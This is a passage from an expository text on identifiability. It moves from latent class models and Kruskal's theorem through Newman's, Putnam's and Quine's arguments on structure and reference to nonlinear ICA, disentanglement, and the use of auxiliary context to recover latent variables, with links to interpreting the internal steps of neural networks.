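t² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2w)² / (w(1 − w)).

In the example each covariance is 0.04 and t is 0.012, so the ratio is 2.25 and w is either 0.2 or 0.8. If w is 0.2, the first class has probability 0.9 and the second 0.4; if w is 0.8, the first has 0.4 and the second 0.9. The two solutions describe the same pair of classes with their names swapped.

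Joseph Kruskal proved the general theorem in the 1970s, for three observed variables with any finite number of values. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, extended its use to many other models. For each variable, write a table with one row per class, listing the probability of each value. Let I be the largest number such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If the three variables have values I₁, I₂ and I₃ with

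I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

and no class is empty, the distribution of the observations determines every parameter up to label switching. For two classes the right-hand side is 6, so each I must be 2. This only requires that the classes differ on every question.

Counting parameters can't replace this condition. Allman and colleagues cite a model, studied by Leo Goodman, with three classes and four yes-or-no questions. It has 14 parameters, fewer than the 15 free probabilities in the data. Yet infinitely many parameter values fit each typical distribution the model can produce, because those distributions vary in only 13 independent directions.

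With more than three questions, the theorem still applies if the analyst groups them into three compound variables. Allman and colleagues found that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no questions are enough for r classes, where the brackets mean rounding up. For fifty classes, 13 questions are enough. Groups of six, six and one have 64, 64 and 2 possible answers, and for typical parameters the left-hand side of Kruskal's condition is 50 + 50 + 2 = 102, exactly what it requires. Grouping also works for hidden Markov models, in which a system moves at random between hidden states and each state gives its own probabilities for the next observation. Given the present state, the past, present and future observations are independent as groups, so they can be the three variables. For r hidden states, 2r − 1 consecutive observations are enough.

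These last results are *generic*, meaning they hold for all parameter values except a set that a random choice would hit with probability zero. Allman and colleagues consider this sufficient for data analysis. It is less reassuring for a system that follows rules, because its parameters are not random. If two classes give the same answers except that one always says "yes" to the last question and the other always says "no", the data also fit a single class that answers that question at random. An analyst studying such a system has to check Kruskal's condition directly.

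The theorem succeeds where the parity example failed because a latent class model rules out most competing explanations in advance. The model assumes that one hidden variable, with a known number of values, explains all the association between several observed variables. That assumption can be false. Suppose an analyst wants to infer which state a city is in from facts about the city, including whether it has an international airport and whether it has a professional sports team. Larger cities tend to have both, even within one state. A model with fifty classes might therefore separate large cities from small ones and merge several small states.

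### Right groups without names, and wrong groups

If the fifty recovered classes are the fifty states in an unknown order, only the names are missing. Someone who knows which state one city in each class belongs to can name every class, and the cities are grouped correctly even without the names. Nonlinear ICA similarly leaves the order of its variables undetermined. The failure is more serious when the recovered groups cut across every concept a person would use, because then no choice of names would make them correct.

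Wrong groups can fit the data very well. Green builds a mixture of five bell curves with means from 0 to 6, close enough together that 1,000 simulated points seem to form one cluster. If those points came from a single natural group with an unusual shape, a mixture of bell curves would need several components to match the shape, and none of them would correspond to anything in nature. Likewise, the lopsided histogram of Weldon's crabs could come from two subspecies or from one population with skewed measurements, and we cannot tell which from the fit of Pearson's two curves.

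Relabelling algorithms don't address this problem. They make "component 2" refer to the same component in every draw, which an analyst needs before averaging anything, but they don't connect that label with a word such as "subspecies". They optimise a criterion that compares draws only with each other, not with the crabs, so they could label Green's five overlapping curves as consistently as two real subspecies.

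Young describes a method that uses outside information to break the symmetry between the labellings. The analyst assigns one or more observations to a component before the analysis starts. If a zoologist had already classified one of the crabs, its component would get the zoologist's name for it. That name is right only if the classification is correct and the whole component is of the same kind. Networks that learn concepts without labels need a similar matching step, with similar risks.

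Latent class results give us more than an abstract pattern. They include each class's response probabilities for known questions, so we can describe a class as "the one whose members usually answer yes to question 1", whatever number it has. Philosophers have asked what remains if we remove such links to known things and keep only the structure.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we know the structure of the unperceived physical world but not its intrinsic character. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), where he explained that two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired so that a relation holds in one exactly where the corresponding relation holds in the other. For example, a group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a set of dots on paper, one for each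 person, with lines joining the dots for acquaintances. The dots and lines don't have to resemble the people or their acquaintance.

Newman's first premise is that if we know only the world's structure, we know only that *some* relation arranges its objects in a certain pattern. His second premise, a fact of logic, is that any collection of objects can be arranged in any pattern with the right number of places, because a relation, as Russell defined it, can be an arbitrary list of pairs. So if we knew only structure, we would know only how many things the world contains.

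Four people form a ring if A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and no other two of them know each other. Saying that four particular people form a ring is informative, since most groups of four don't. But we can also define a relation that holds between Dallas and Oakland, Oakland and Houston, Houston and Austin, Austin and Dallas, and no other pair. Under that relation these cities form a ring too, and we could define such a relation for any four objects. The claim about people is informative because its relation, acquaintance, was specified in advance.

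The same problem arises for an explanatory model. If an analyst may pair the model's named steps with any states of a system, then the claim that the system has the structure "city, then state, then capital" requires little more than enough states to match the steps. The claim becomes substantial when the analyst independently fixes what counts as a state and what counts as one state leading to another.

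Philosophers disagree about how damaging Newman's objection is. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, replies that the charge of triviality fails to show that structural claims are uninformative, and suggests that such claims may be the most we can hope for. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, separates two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations or other satisfy the theory, which tells us only how many objects there are. On the second, our knowledge picks out one structure, except for which object is which, and is far from trivial. The second reading resembles knowing the latent classes without their names, but it assumes that we can already pick out the relations. Newman saw that a defender of Russell would have to restrict what counts as a relation, and the later debate about reference centred on the same kind of restriction.

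### Permuted reference and indeterminate translation

Hilary Putnam, in work from around 1980, applied a similar argument to the reference of words:

1. The only thing that settles what our words refer to is that the sentences we accept should come out true.
2. If one assignment of objects to words makes those sentences true, many others do as well.
3. Therefore nothing settles which assignment is the right one.

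A permutation proves the second premise. Suppose every name for Dallas now refers to Oakland, and every name for Oakland now refers to Dallas. Suppose every predicate also changes to match, so that "is in Texas" applies to Oakland, Houston and El Paso but not to Dallas. "Dallas is in Texas" is still true, because "Dallas" now refers to Oakland and "is in Texas" applies to Oakland. Every other sentence keeps its truth value for the same reason. This is Anderson's translation r between pictures and propositions, applied to words and things.

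Putnam also showed that the words in a sentence can be reinterpreted without changing its truth value in any possible situation, not just the actual one. His example is "A cat is on a mat." In situations where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words refer to cats and mats as usual. In all other situations, they refer to things that make the sentence false.

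W. V. Quine reached a related conclusion in 1960 by imagining a linguist who studies an unknown language. A speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate this as "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. The linguist cannot settle the translation by pointing to a rabbit's ear and then its foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The ear and foot are different parts of the same rabbit, but the question uses the speaker's word for "same". A linguist who translates "gavagai" as "undetached part of a rabbit" can translate that word as "belongs to the same rabbit as" and predict the same answers.

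Quine argued from three premises that there is no fact about which translation is right. First, the evidence for a translation consists of what speakers say and accept in observable circumstances. Second, different systems of translation fit all that evidence, because a change to one word can be offset by changes to others. Third, there is no fact about meaning beyond what such evidence could reveal. The first two premises establish only that meaning is not identifiable from behaviour. Someone who rejects the third can hold that the speaker means rabbits even though this evidence could never prove it, just as a in y = abx has a definite value that measurements of y cannot reveal.

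### Natural properties, causes and real patterns

In *Putnam's Paradox*, David Lewis (1984) rejects Putnam's first premise and argues that the world itself limits what words can refer to. Most collections of things are arbitrary, and only a few follow what he calls "objective joints in nature". On his view, the correct interpretation best balances making our theory true against giving its words natural referents. Naturalness comes in degrees, decreasing from silver things to metal things, then green things, then "grue" things. (Grue is a philosophers' invention, in one version the colour of things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.) Lewis ranks the fundamental properties of physics, such as mass and charge, highest, and ranks others by the length of the chain of definitions connecting them to these.

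Putnam anticipated such proposals, arguing that a theory of natural properties is just more theory, and that a permutation can make its sentences true as well by changing what "natural" refers to. Lewis replies that this confuses the constraint with a description of it. The referents must actually be natural, and it is not enough for the sentence "the referents are natural" to be true on some interpretation. This seems right, because a relabelling can change what the word "natural" applies to without changing which properties are natural.

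It is less clear how much the constraint achieves. It rules out interpretations on which "cat" refers to cherries in some worlds. But Lewis admits in a footnote that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts, from Quine's example, seem only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. The constraint also doesn't single out one of the three routes to the parity of three bits, because they are equally natural. Lewis is confident that some constraint blocks Putnam's conclusion because the conclusion is so plainly false. This comes close to what Koopmans and Reiersol warned against, adopting a restriction because it makes something identifiable. But Lewis also has independent support, since physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental, and those who treat all classifications as equal have to explain what physicists are discovering.

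Causal theories offer a different constraint on reference. Putnam (1973) had himself argued that a speaker's psychological state doesn't settle what a word refers to. He imagined a planet like Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Speakers on the two planets could be in the same state of mind and still refer to different liquids, because they have lived among different liquids. On a causal theory, "Dallas" refers to Dallas because our use of the name goes back through other speakers to that city, and Putnam's permuted assignment fails because no such chain leads to Oakland.

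Putnam later made the same "just more theory" objection to causal theories, and Lewis's reply defends them equally well. Lewis preferred to include the causal facts in the descriptions we associate with words, because he thought the causal theory often works but not always. One limit is that whenever a rabbit causes someone to say "gavagai", a stage of that rabbit and some of its parts also cause it, so the causal chain alone does not determine which of them the word refers to. An observer of inputs and outputs faces a further difficulty, because two systems with identical behaviour can have different histories. If history determines what their internal states refer to, the observer needs evidence about that history.

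Daniel Dennett took nearly the opposite view and questioned whether there is anything to find beyond behaviour. In his view, to believe something or to have a concept is to behave in a way that others can predict by attributing that belief or concept. He still considered such states real. In 1991 he argued that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, even if the description allows a few errors. Suppose a system answers questions about the governor, laws, neighbours and capital of the state containing Dallas, and its answers all fit with Dallas being in Texas. Attributing the belief that Dallas is in Texas replaces a long list of separate answers, so the pattern is real, and for Dennett, having the belief consists only of showing this pattern.

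Dennett accepted that two attributions might occasionally fit equally well, with no fact to decide between them. He thought this would be rare, and compared it to a crossword with two solutions, which is possible but very hard to construct if the puzzle is large. The comparison supports his view for rich behaviour, where each attribution has to fit many others. It gives less support for narrow tasks such as parity, where there are few constraints and at least three attributions fit.

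Dennett's account also changes the question. Under his standard, behaviour can establish that a system has the concept of Texas, because having the concept doesn't require the system to pass through a Texas step on the way to "Austin". A table that listed the right answer to every question about Dallas would show the same pattern as a system that first found the state, so both would have the concept. He could fairly object that nobody could build such a table for open-ended conversation, but it would be easy to build one for a thousand cities and a few questions.

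## Why latent variables cannot be recovered from a nonlinear mixture alone

In the latent class model, one hidden variable lies behind every answer. Often several hidden quantities combine in each observation. If two people talk in a room with two microphones, each microphone picks up both voices, in proportions that depend on where it stands. *Independent component analysis*, or ICA, tries to recover the separate voices from the recordings alone. Its main assumption is that the hidden quantities, which researchers call *sources*, vary independently of one another. The recordings are *mixtures* of the sources. (The word meant something else for Weldon's crabs, each of which came from a single group.)

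### Linear mixtures

In the simplest case, every recording is a weighted sum of the sources:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂ and x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂.

The observer knows neither the weights nor the sources. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, showed that both can still be recovered, up to permutation and rescaling, if the sources are independent and at most one is normally distributed. The order cannot be determined for the same reason as in label switching, and the scale cannot be determined for the same reason as in y = abx.

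Two fair coins show what independence contributes. Let s₁ and s₂ each be −1 or 1, and compare them with the rival sources

t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2,

which are the original pair rotated by 45 degrees. The rivals have the same means and variances as the coins, and they are also uncorrelated, so an analyst who looked only at correlations could not choose between the two pairs. But t₁ and t₂ are not independent. Whenever t₁ is not zero, the coins match, and t₂ must be zero. Independence therefore rules out the rivals.

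In the same example, the sum t₁ takes its middle value half the time and each extreme a quarter of the time, so it looks more like a bell curve than a single coin does. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) explains that sums of independent quantities usually behave this way. An algorithm can therefore find the sources by searching for the weighted sums of the recordings that look least like a bell curve.

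### Why normal sources stay mixed

Now let s₁ and s₂ be independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their joint density is

(1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Its graph is a round hill that looks the same after any rotation. This time t₁ and t₂ are themselves independent standard normals, as is the pair at every other angle, so independence rules out none of them. A single normal source causes no trouble, because there is no other normal source to rotate it with. If there are several, ICA still recovers the non-normal sources but leaves the normal ones mixed with each other.

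Psychologists knew this problem as *factor rotation* long before ICA. Suppose verbal ability and numerical ability are independent and normal, and together explain pupils' scores on a set of tests. Rotating these factors by 45 degrees gives a general ability (the sum of the two) and a relative strength in numbers over words (their difference). Both pairs of factors predict the same scores. Louis Thurstone recommended the rotation in which each test depends on as few factors as possible, which makes the factors easier to name. But every other rotation fits the scores equally well, so we can't tell from the scores whether pupils have a general ability or two separate ones.

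### Nonlinear mixtures

Non-normal sources rescue the linear case, so we might hope that they also rescue the case where the observations are any invertible function of the sources, x = f(s). They do not. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions. For two continuous observed variables, their construction has two steps, which go back to work by Georges Darmois in the early 1950s:

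1. Replace x₁ with y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), the proportion of observations whose first value is no greater than x₁.
2. Replace x₂ with y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), the corresponding proportion among observations that share this value of x₁.

The first output, y₁, is uniform between 0 and 1, since 30 per cent of observations have a y₁ of 0.3 or less, and likewise for every other percentage. Among observations with the same x₁, y₂ is uniform for the same reason. The distribution of y₂ is therefore the same for every x₁, so y₁ and y₂ are independent. We can also recover x₁ from y₁, and then x₂ from x₁ and y₂. The observations are thus an invertible function of two independent variables, which is all that the model requires of its sources, even though we constructed these variables without using the true sources.

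Take two independent waiting times, s₁ and s₂, each exponential with a mean of 1 minute, so that the chance of waiting longer than t minutes is e^(−t). An observer records their total, x₁ = s₁ + s₂, and their difference, x₂ = s₁ − s₂. The joint density of the waits is e^(−s₁)e^(−s₂) = e^(−x₁). It depends only on the total, so for a given total, every way of splitting it is equally likely. The construction then gives

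y₁ = 1 − (1 + x₁)e^(−x₁) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/(2x₁) = s₁/(s₁ + s₂).

| s₁ | s₂ | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The first recovered variable tracks the total wait, and the second is the first wait's share of that total. Only the first wait changes between the first two rows, yet both recovered variables change. The observer has found two independent quantities that explain the data perfectly, but neither is one of the two waits.

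Knowing the shape of the distributions doesn't help either. Replacing each y with −ln(1 − y) gives two independent exponential variables with a mean of 1, like the waits. Hyvärinen and colleagues note in their review that, in general, we can give the constructed variables whatever distributions the true sources have. They also note that the observer can begin with any function of x₁ and x₂ instead of x₁, so any such function could count as a source.

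The mixture in this example is linear. An observer who knew that could recover the two waits with linear ICA, since exponential variables are not normal. The total and the share are an alternative pair of latent variables only if the observer also allows nonlinear mixtures. All the data helps to determine the weights of a linear mixture, but the weights of a smooth nonlinear mixture can vary by region, so data from one region does not determine them in another.

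Overlooking this freedom can undermine a proof. Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan claimed in 2021 that latent variables are identifiable, up to order and a separate function of each, if every combination of their values can occur. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues gave a counterexample in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022). They spread points evenly over a square from −1 to 1 in each direction, then rotated each ring around the centre by an angle that depends on its radius, leaving everything beyond radius 0.9 in place. Rotating a ring doesn't change how densely its points are spread, so the square stays evenly covered and every combination of values can still occur. But with their settings the point (0.5, 0) moves to about (0.07, −0.50), so a value that belonged to the first variable now belongs almost entirely to the second. Wang and Jordan added an assumption to their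 theorem, but Ghosh and colleagues thought it unclear what this would require of the process that generated the data.

### The impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when they trained networks to separate the factors behind images, such as an object's shape, size and position. A representation is *disentangled* if changing one true factor changes only one learned variable, and training is *unsupervised* if the network sees the images but not the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the models and the data. For any two or more independent continuous factors z, they constructed infinitely many alternative sets of variables ẑ that have the same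 distribution as z, but in which every variable depends on every original factor.

The proof uses the rotation of normal variables:

1. Replace each factor with its distribution function, which makes it uniform.
2. Convert each uniform variable into a standard normal one.
3. Rotate the normal variables so that each new one depends on all the old ones. They are still independent standard normals.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

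Two uniform factors with values 0.50 and 0.84 correspond to the standard normal values 0 and 1. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71, which convert back to the uniform values 0.76 and 0.76. If the first original factor rises to 0.84 and the second stays at 0.84, the rotated factors become 0.92 and 0.50, so changing one original factor changes both rotated ones.

A decoder that converts ẑ back into z and then generates the image from z produces the same images. A learning method given only the images must therefore return the same answer whichever set of factors produced them, and that answer can't be disentangled with respect to both sets. The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, so it doesn't rule out success on particular kinds of data. To succeed, the method must favour certain solutions, and those solutions must be the true ones for that data.

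Locatello and colleagues also tested the leading methods of the time. All six were versions of the *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from noisy copies of them. Each method adds a different penalty to encourage separate factors. With seven sets of images, six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting, they trained more than 12,000 models. (A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.)

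On average, the choice of method accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together accounted for 59 per cent, and the random seed for the rest. The seed often mattered enough for a run with a bad setting to beat one with a good setting. Computing the scores requires knowing the true factors, and Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify the good runs without that knowledge. Settings chosen for their high scores did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in 80.7 per cent of trials on the same images with a new seed, but in only 59.3 per cent of trials on a different set of images.

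We would expect differences between seeds if many solutions fit equally well, but they could also arise because some runs trained badly. If bad training were the cause, the runs with the best fit should have the best-separated factors, but Locatello and colleagues saw no clear pattern like this. Their longer study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covered more than 14,000 models and eight sets of images and reached the same conclusions. It also found that different scores sometimes give conflicting results about which representations are disentangled.

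### Why networks often find sensible factors anyway

Without any labels, VAEs often separate factors that people recognise, which seems to contradict the theorem. If the theorem is correct, this separation must come from an assumption in the method or a feature of the data. The theorem does not establish which, and researchers have been trying to find out ever since.

VAEs may disentangle latent variables because the encoder adds noise to each one separately, a choice their designers made for convenience. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) recounts how Rolinek and colleagues traced disentanglement to this choice in 2019. The separate noise aligns the latent variables with the directions in which the images vary most, so different rotations of the latent variables are no longer equivalent. Later work found that this separates the true factors only when the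 pattern of variation in the data matches them. Another possible explanation is that VAEs favour simple features. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) reports over 100,000 experiments in which VAEs with independent latent variables tended to separate features of low complexity.

In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) explicitly assume that changing one factor always moves the observation at right angles to the movement that any other factor causes. With a further technical condition, this makes independent factors identifiable up to their order and a separate transformation of each, provided at most one is normally distributed. They extend the result to dependent factors when all combinations of values can occur. This work is compatible with the impossibility results, which place no such restriction on the mixture, although Simon and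 colleagues present it as a challenge to them.

Whether this assumption helps depends on how someone chose to measure the system, as the waiting times show. Lengthening the first wait by a minute moves the recordings (x₁, x₂) by (1, 1), and lengthening the second moves them by (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, while those for the total and the share generally are not, so the assumption keeps the true sources and excludes that rival. If the observer had instead recorded the total and the first wait, which contain the same information as the total and the difference, the two directions would be (1, 1) and (1, 0). These are not at right angles, so the assumption would exclude the true sources.

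The useful assumption can also come from the task. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) examined networks that predict properties of molecules and asked how well they separate a molecule's geometry from its composition. The property a network had learned to predict affected this separation more than its architecture did. Geometry and composition were known in advance, which makes the problem easier than discovering unknown factors.

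### From sources of data to steps in a network

All these theorems concern variables that generated the observed data. To apply them to the steps inside a network, an analyst must also assume that the observations are a mixture of those steps. If the observations are the network's outputs, the outputs must depend on the inputs only through the named steps. The function from steps to outputs must also be invertible, so that no two combinations of steps give the same output. Finally, the steps must vary independently over the inputs the analyst tries.

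Suppose a network reads two bus timetables and outputs the total wait and the difference between the waits. An analyst proposes that it first computes each wait. If the waits vary as in the earlier example, the outputs are an invertible mixture of independent intermediate values, so the theorems apply. The analyst can recover the two waits up to order and scale by assuming that the last step is linear. But if the last step can be any invertible function, the analyst can't rule out that the network instead first computes the total wait and one wait's share of it.

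Even the positive result assumes that such steps exist. It shows that if the network computes two independent quantities and then combines them linearly, those quantities are the waits. But the network might compute the total directly from the timetables and never represent either wait.

The Dallas question is much further from meeting these conditions. The state and what the question asks about it can't both be recovered from the single word "Austin", because "Name a city in Texas" could have the same answer. Whether the state and the question type are independent also depends partly on which prompts the analyst chooses. They are independent if every type of question appears equally often for every state, but in ordinary text, questions about some states may be mostly about their politics.

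Someone testing a network sees the inputs and can choose them, whereas the observer in nonlinear ICA sees only the mixtures. The unidentifiability of nonlinear ICA therefore does not by itself show that a network's steps are unidentifiable. The case against identifying steps from behaviour rests instead on the many ways to divide one function into two. The results on nonlinear mixtures show that accepting only explanations whose steps vary independently would not solve this problem. If the last step can be any invertible function of continuous quantities, infinitely many rival explanations still meet that requirement.

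## What auxiliary information makes recoverable

An observer of the two waiting times can rule out the total and the first wait's share of it by comparing different kinds of day. On weekdays both waits have a mean of 1 minute. Suppose that on Sundays the mean of the first wait is 2 minutes and that of the second is still 1. The two waits remain independent, but the total and the share do not. On Sundays the first wait makes up, on average, 54 per cent of a 1-minute total and 81 per cent of a 10-minute total, because very long totals usually come from the slower bus.

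The kind of day is *auxiliary information*, an observation beyond the mixture. It helps only because the recordings are the same function of the waits every day, so an explanation must use the same two variables on weekdays and Sundays. This rules out the total and the share, which are not independent on Sundays. The Darmois construction could produce two independent variables from the Sunday data alone, but they generally would not be independent on weekdays.

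### Latents that depend on an observed context

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, turned this idea into a general method. They add an observed variable u and assume that the latent variables depend on u but are independent of each other once u is known:

p(z | u) = p(z₁ | u) × … × p(zₙ | u).

The mixing function f is unknown but invertible, and it doesn't change with u. The variable u could be the time, the recent past, a class label, or the sound that accompanies an image. The latents need not be independent overall. If rush hour lengthens both waits, long first waits tend to go with long second waits over a whole day, even if the two are independent within each hour.

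Some choices of u break the assumption. Hyvärinen and colleagues warn against using a function of the observations. If u is the total wait, for example, the first wait determines the second among trials with the same total, so they are not independent. The assumption also fails if a road closure delays both buses within the same hour. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls this kind of model restrictive because it cannot capture such dependence.

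Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, give each latent a distribution from an exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal and many other common distributions:

p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] exp(∑ⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)).

Here i indexes the n latents and j runs from 1 to k. The functions Tᵢⱼ are the *statistics* of latent i, and the context u sets the weight λᵢⱼ(u) on each one. Qᵢ is a factor of the density that doesn't depend on the context, and Zᵢ(u) makes the density integrate to 1. A normal latent with mean μ and variance σ² has two statistics, z and z², with weights μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²).

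Their theorem concerns observations x = f(z) + noise and has four conditions:

1. The noise is independent of the latents, and its characteristic function is nonzero almost everywhere. This lets us work back from the noisy distribution to the noise-free one.
2. Different values of the latents always give different values of f(z).
3. The statistics are differentiable almost everywhere, and none of a latent's statistics is a weighted sum of its others.
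4. There are nk + 1 contexts, u₀ to uₙₖ, for which the differences λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀) form an invertible matrix L.

If a rival model with latents z̃ and statistics T̃ gives the same distribution of x in every context, then

T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c

for some invertible matrix A and constant vector c. The rival's statistics are therefore a linear function of the true ones, apart from a constant.

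Without noise, log p(x | u) is the sum of a term that depends only on x, a term that depends only on u, and ∑ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u). The first term contains all the stretching and squeezing that f does to the density, which gave nonlinear mixtures so much freedom. This term is the same in every context, so the proof removes it by subtracting the equation for u₀ from the equations for the other contexts. That leaves nk linear equations in the nk statistics Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ), and inverting L solves them.

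Khemakhem and colleagues show that if each latent has at least two statistics and f is smooth enough, A can only match each latent with one rival latent. The latents are then identifiable up to their order and a separate function applied to each. For normal latents, that function must be a straight line. If z were a quadratic function of z̃, z² would contain a z̃⁴ term, but z² must be a weighted sum of z̃ and z̃², plus a constant.

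### Counting the contexts

Two normal latents whose means and variances both change have n = 2 and k = 2, so the theorem requires 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 contexts. These five are suitable:

| Context | Mean and variance of z₁ | Mean and variance of z₂ | Change in the four weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | – |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | (0, 0.25, 0, 0) |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
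| 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0.25) |

The four changes are linearly independent, so L is invertible. If the two latents always had the same mean and variance as each other, every change would have the form (a, b, a, b), and even a thousand contexts would give only two independent directions. With fewer than five contexts, the theorem no longer guarantees that every rival is excluded, but some still can be, as when a single Sunday was enough to exclude the total and the share.

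Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five latents and 40 contexts of 1,000 observations each. With two statistics per latent, the theorem would require eleven contexts. The recovered latents had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true ones, while three kinds of VAE that ignored the context did much worse. The data were designed to meet the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment does not test those assumptions.

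The theorem assumes conditions far from those in which networks are trained. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists what the theory requires in practice: unlimited data, an infinitely flexible model, an approximation that can match the true distribution of the latents given the data, and training that finds the global optimum. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew their claim that the result covers discrete observations after finding an error in the proof, although their experiments suggest that recovery is possible with discrete data too. This matters for language models because words are discrete, so an observer who sees only the words can't rely on this theorem. An observer who sees the probability of every next word has continuous observations.

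### When only the means change

Suppose instead that each normal latent has a fixed variance of 1 and only its mean depends on the context. The weight on z² is then constant and cancels in the subtraction, leaving one statistic per latent. Three contexts are now enough for two latents, but the theorem gives only z = Az̃ + c, and Khemakhem and colleagues proved that A can't be narrowed down to a reordering.

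The reason is again factor rotation, because the context moves the centre of the latents' round distribution but doesn't change its shape. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees, and the centres with them, gives another pair of latents that are independent in every context. A context that raises the mean of z₁ by 1 then raises one rotated latent's mean by 0.71 and lowers the other's by 0.71. Adding more contexts of this kind doesn't rule out the rotation, because their centres can be rotated in the same way.

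Unequal changes in variance distinguish the original variables from the rotated ones. In a context where z₁ has variance 4 and z₂ has variance 1, the rotated variables have a covariance of −1.5, so they are no longer independent.

A few labels can resolve a linear ambiguity, as with the resistor's temperature. With two recovered variables and an unknown shift, three noiseless labelled examples are enough if they don't lie on a line. No fixed number of labels would be enough if the concept could be any nonlinear function of the recovered variables.

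### Time, pairs, interventions, sparsity and clusters

Time is often the easiest context to record. An analyst can cut a recording into segments and train a network to tell which segment each observation came from, so the network has to represent whatever changes between segments. The analyst can also use the recent past as u. Hyvärinen and colleagues cover both cases with the same procedure, training a network to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs with u shuffled. The ideal score for this task is a difference between two log densities, so the effect of f cancels as it does in the proof above.

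However, a network can perform its training task accurately without separating the latents. Khemakhem and colleagues found this when they trained a network to recognise segments in a dataset they had built so that one variable alone was almost enough to identify the segment.

Pairs of observations can also help if the observer knows that each pair differs in only one latent. Only one variable in an acceptable explanation can then change between the two observations. Lengthening the first wait from 1 to 3 minutes while the second stays at 1 changes both the total, from 2 to 4, and the first wait's share of it, from 0.5 to 0.75, so this pair rules out an explanation that uses total and share as its variables. If f is continuous and there are pairs for every latent at every value, the latents can be recovered up to their order and a separate function applied to each. Pairs can't separate two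 latents that always change together.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) compares classes instead of single observations. In photographs of sharks and turtles, for example, "predator" and "sleek body" belong only to sharks and "shell" only to turtles. Under the paper's conditions, comparing the two classes separates the concepts unique to each from all the others, without assuming a particular family of distributions. Concepts that similar classes share stay unidentifiable unless other classes differ in them. The approach can identify some concepts even when the data are too uniform to identify them all.

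With interventions on latents, the latents may cause one another, which conditional independence rules out. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) studies linear mixtures in which each environment fixes several latents and the observer doesn't know which ones. A fixed latent doesn't vary, so the observations in each environment vary only along the directions of the free latents. The single direction common to all the environments where a given latent is free is therefore that latent's direction.

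This works if, for any two latents, some environment fixes the first but not the second, and another does the reverse. Four environments are enough for six latents, because we can fix each latent in a different pair. Eight are enough for seventy. If we fixed one latent at a time, the number of environments needed would grow in proportion to the number of latents. With a baseline environment and a suitable change in the noise, Lee and colleagues also recover the causal graph. For general nonlinear mixtures, *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) uses baseline data and two hard interventions per latent, which cut the latent off from its causes and give it a new distribution.

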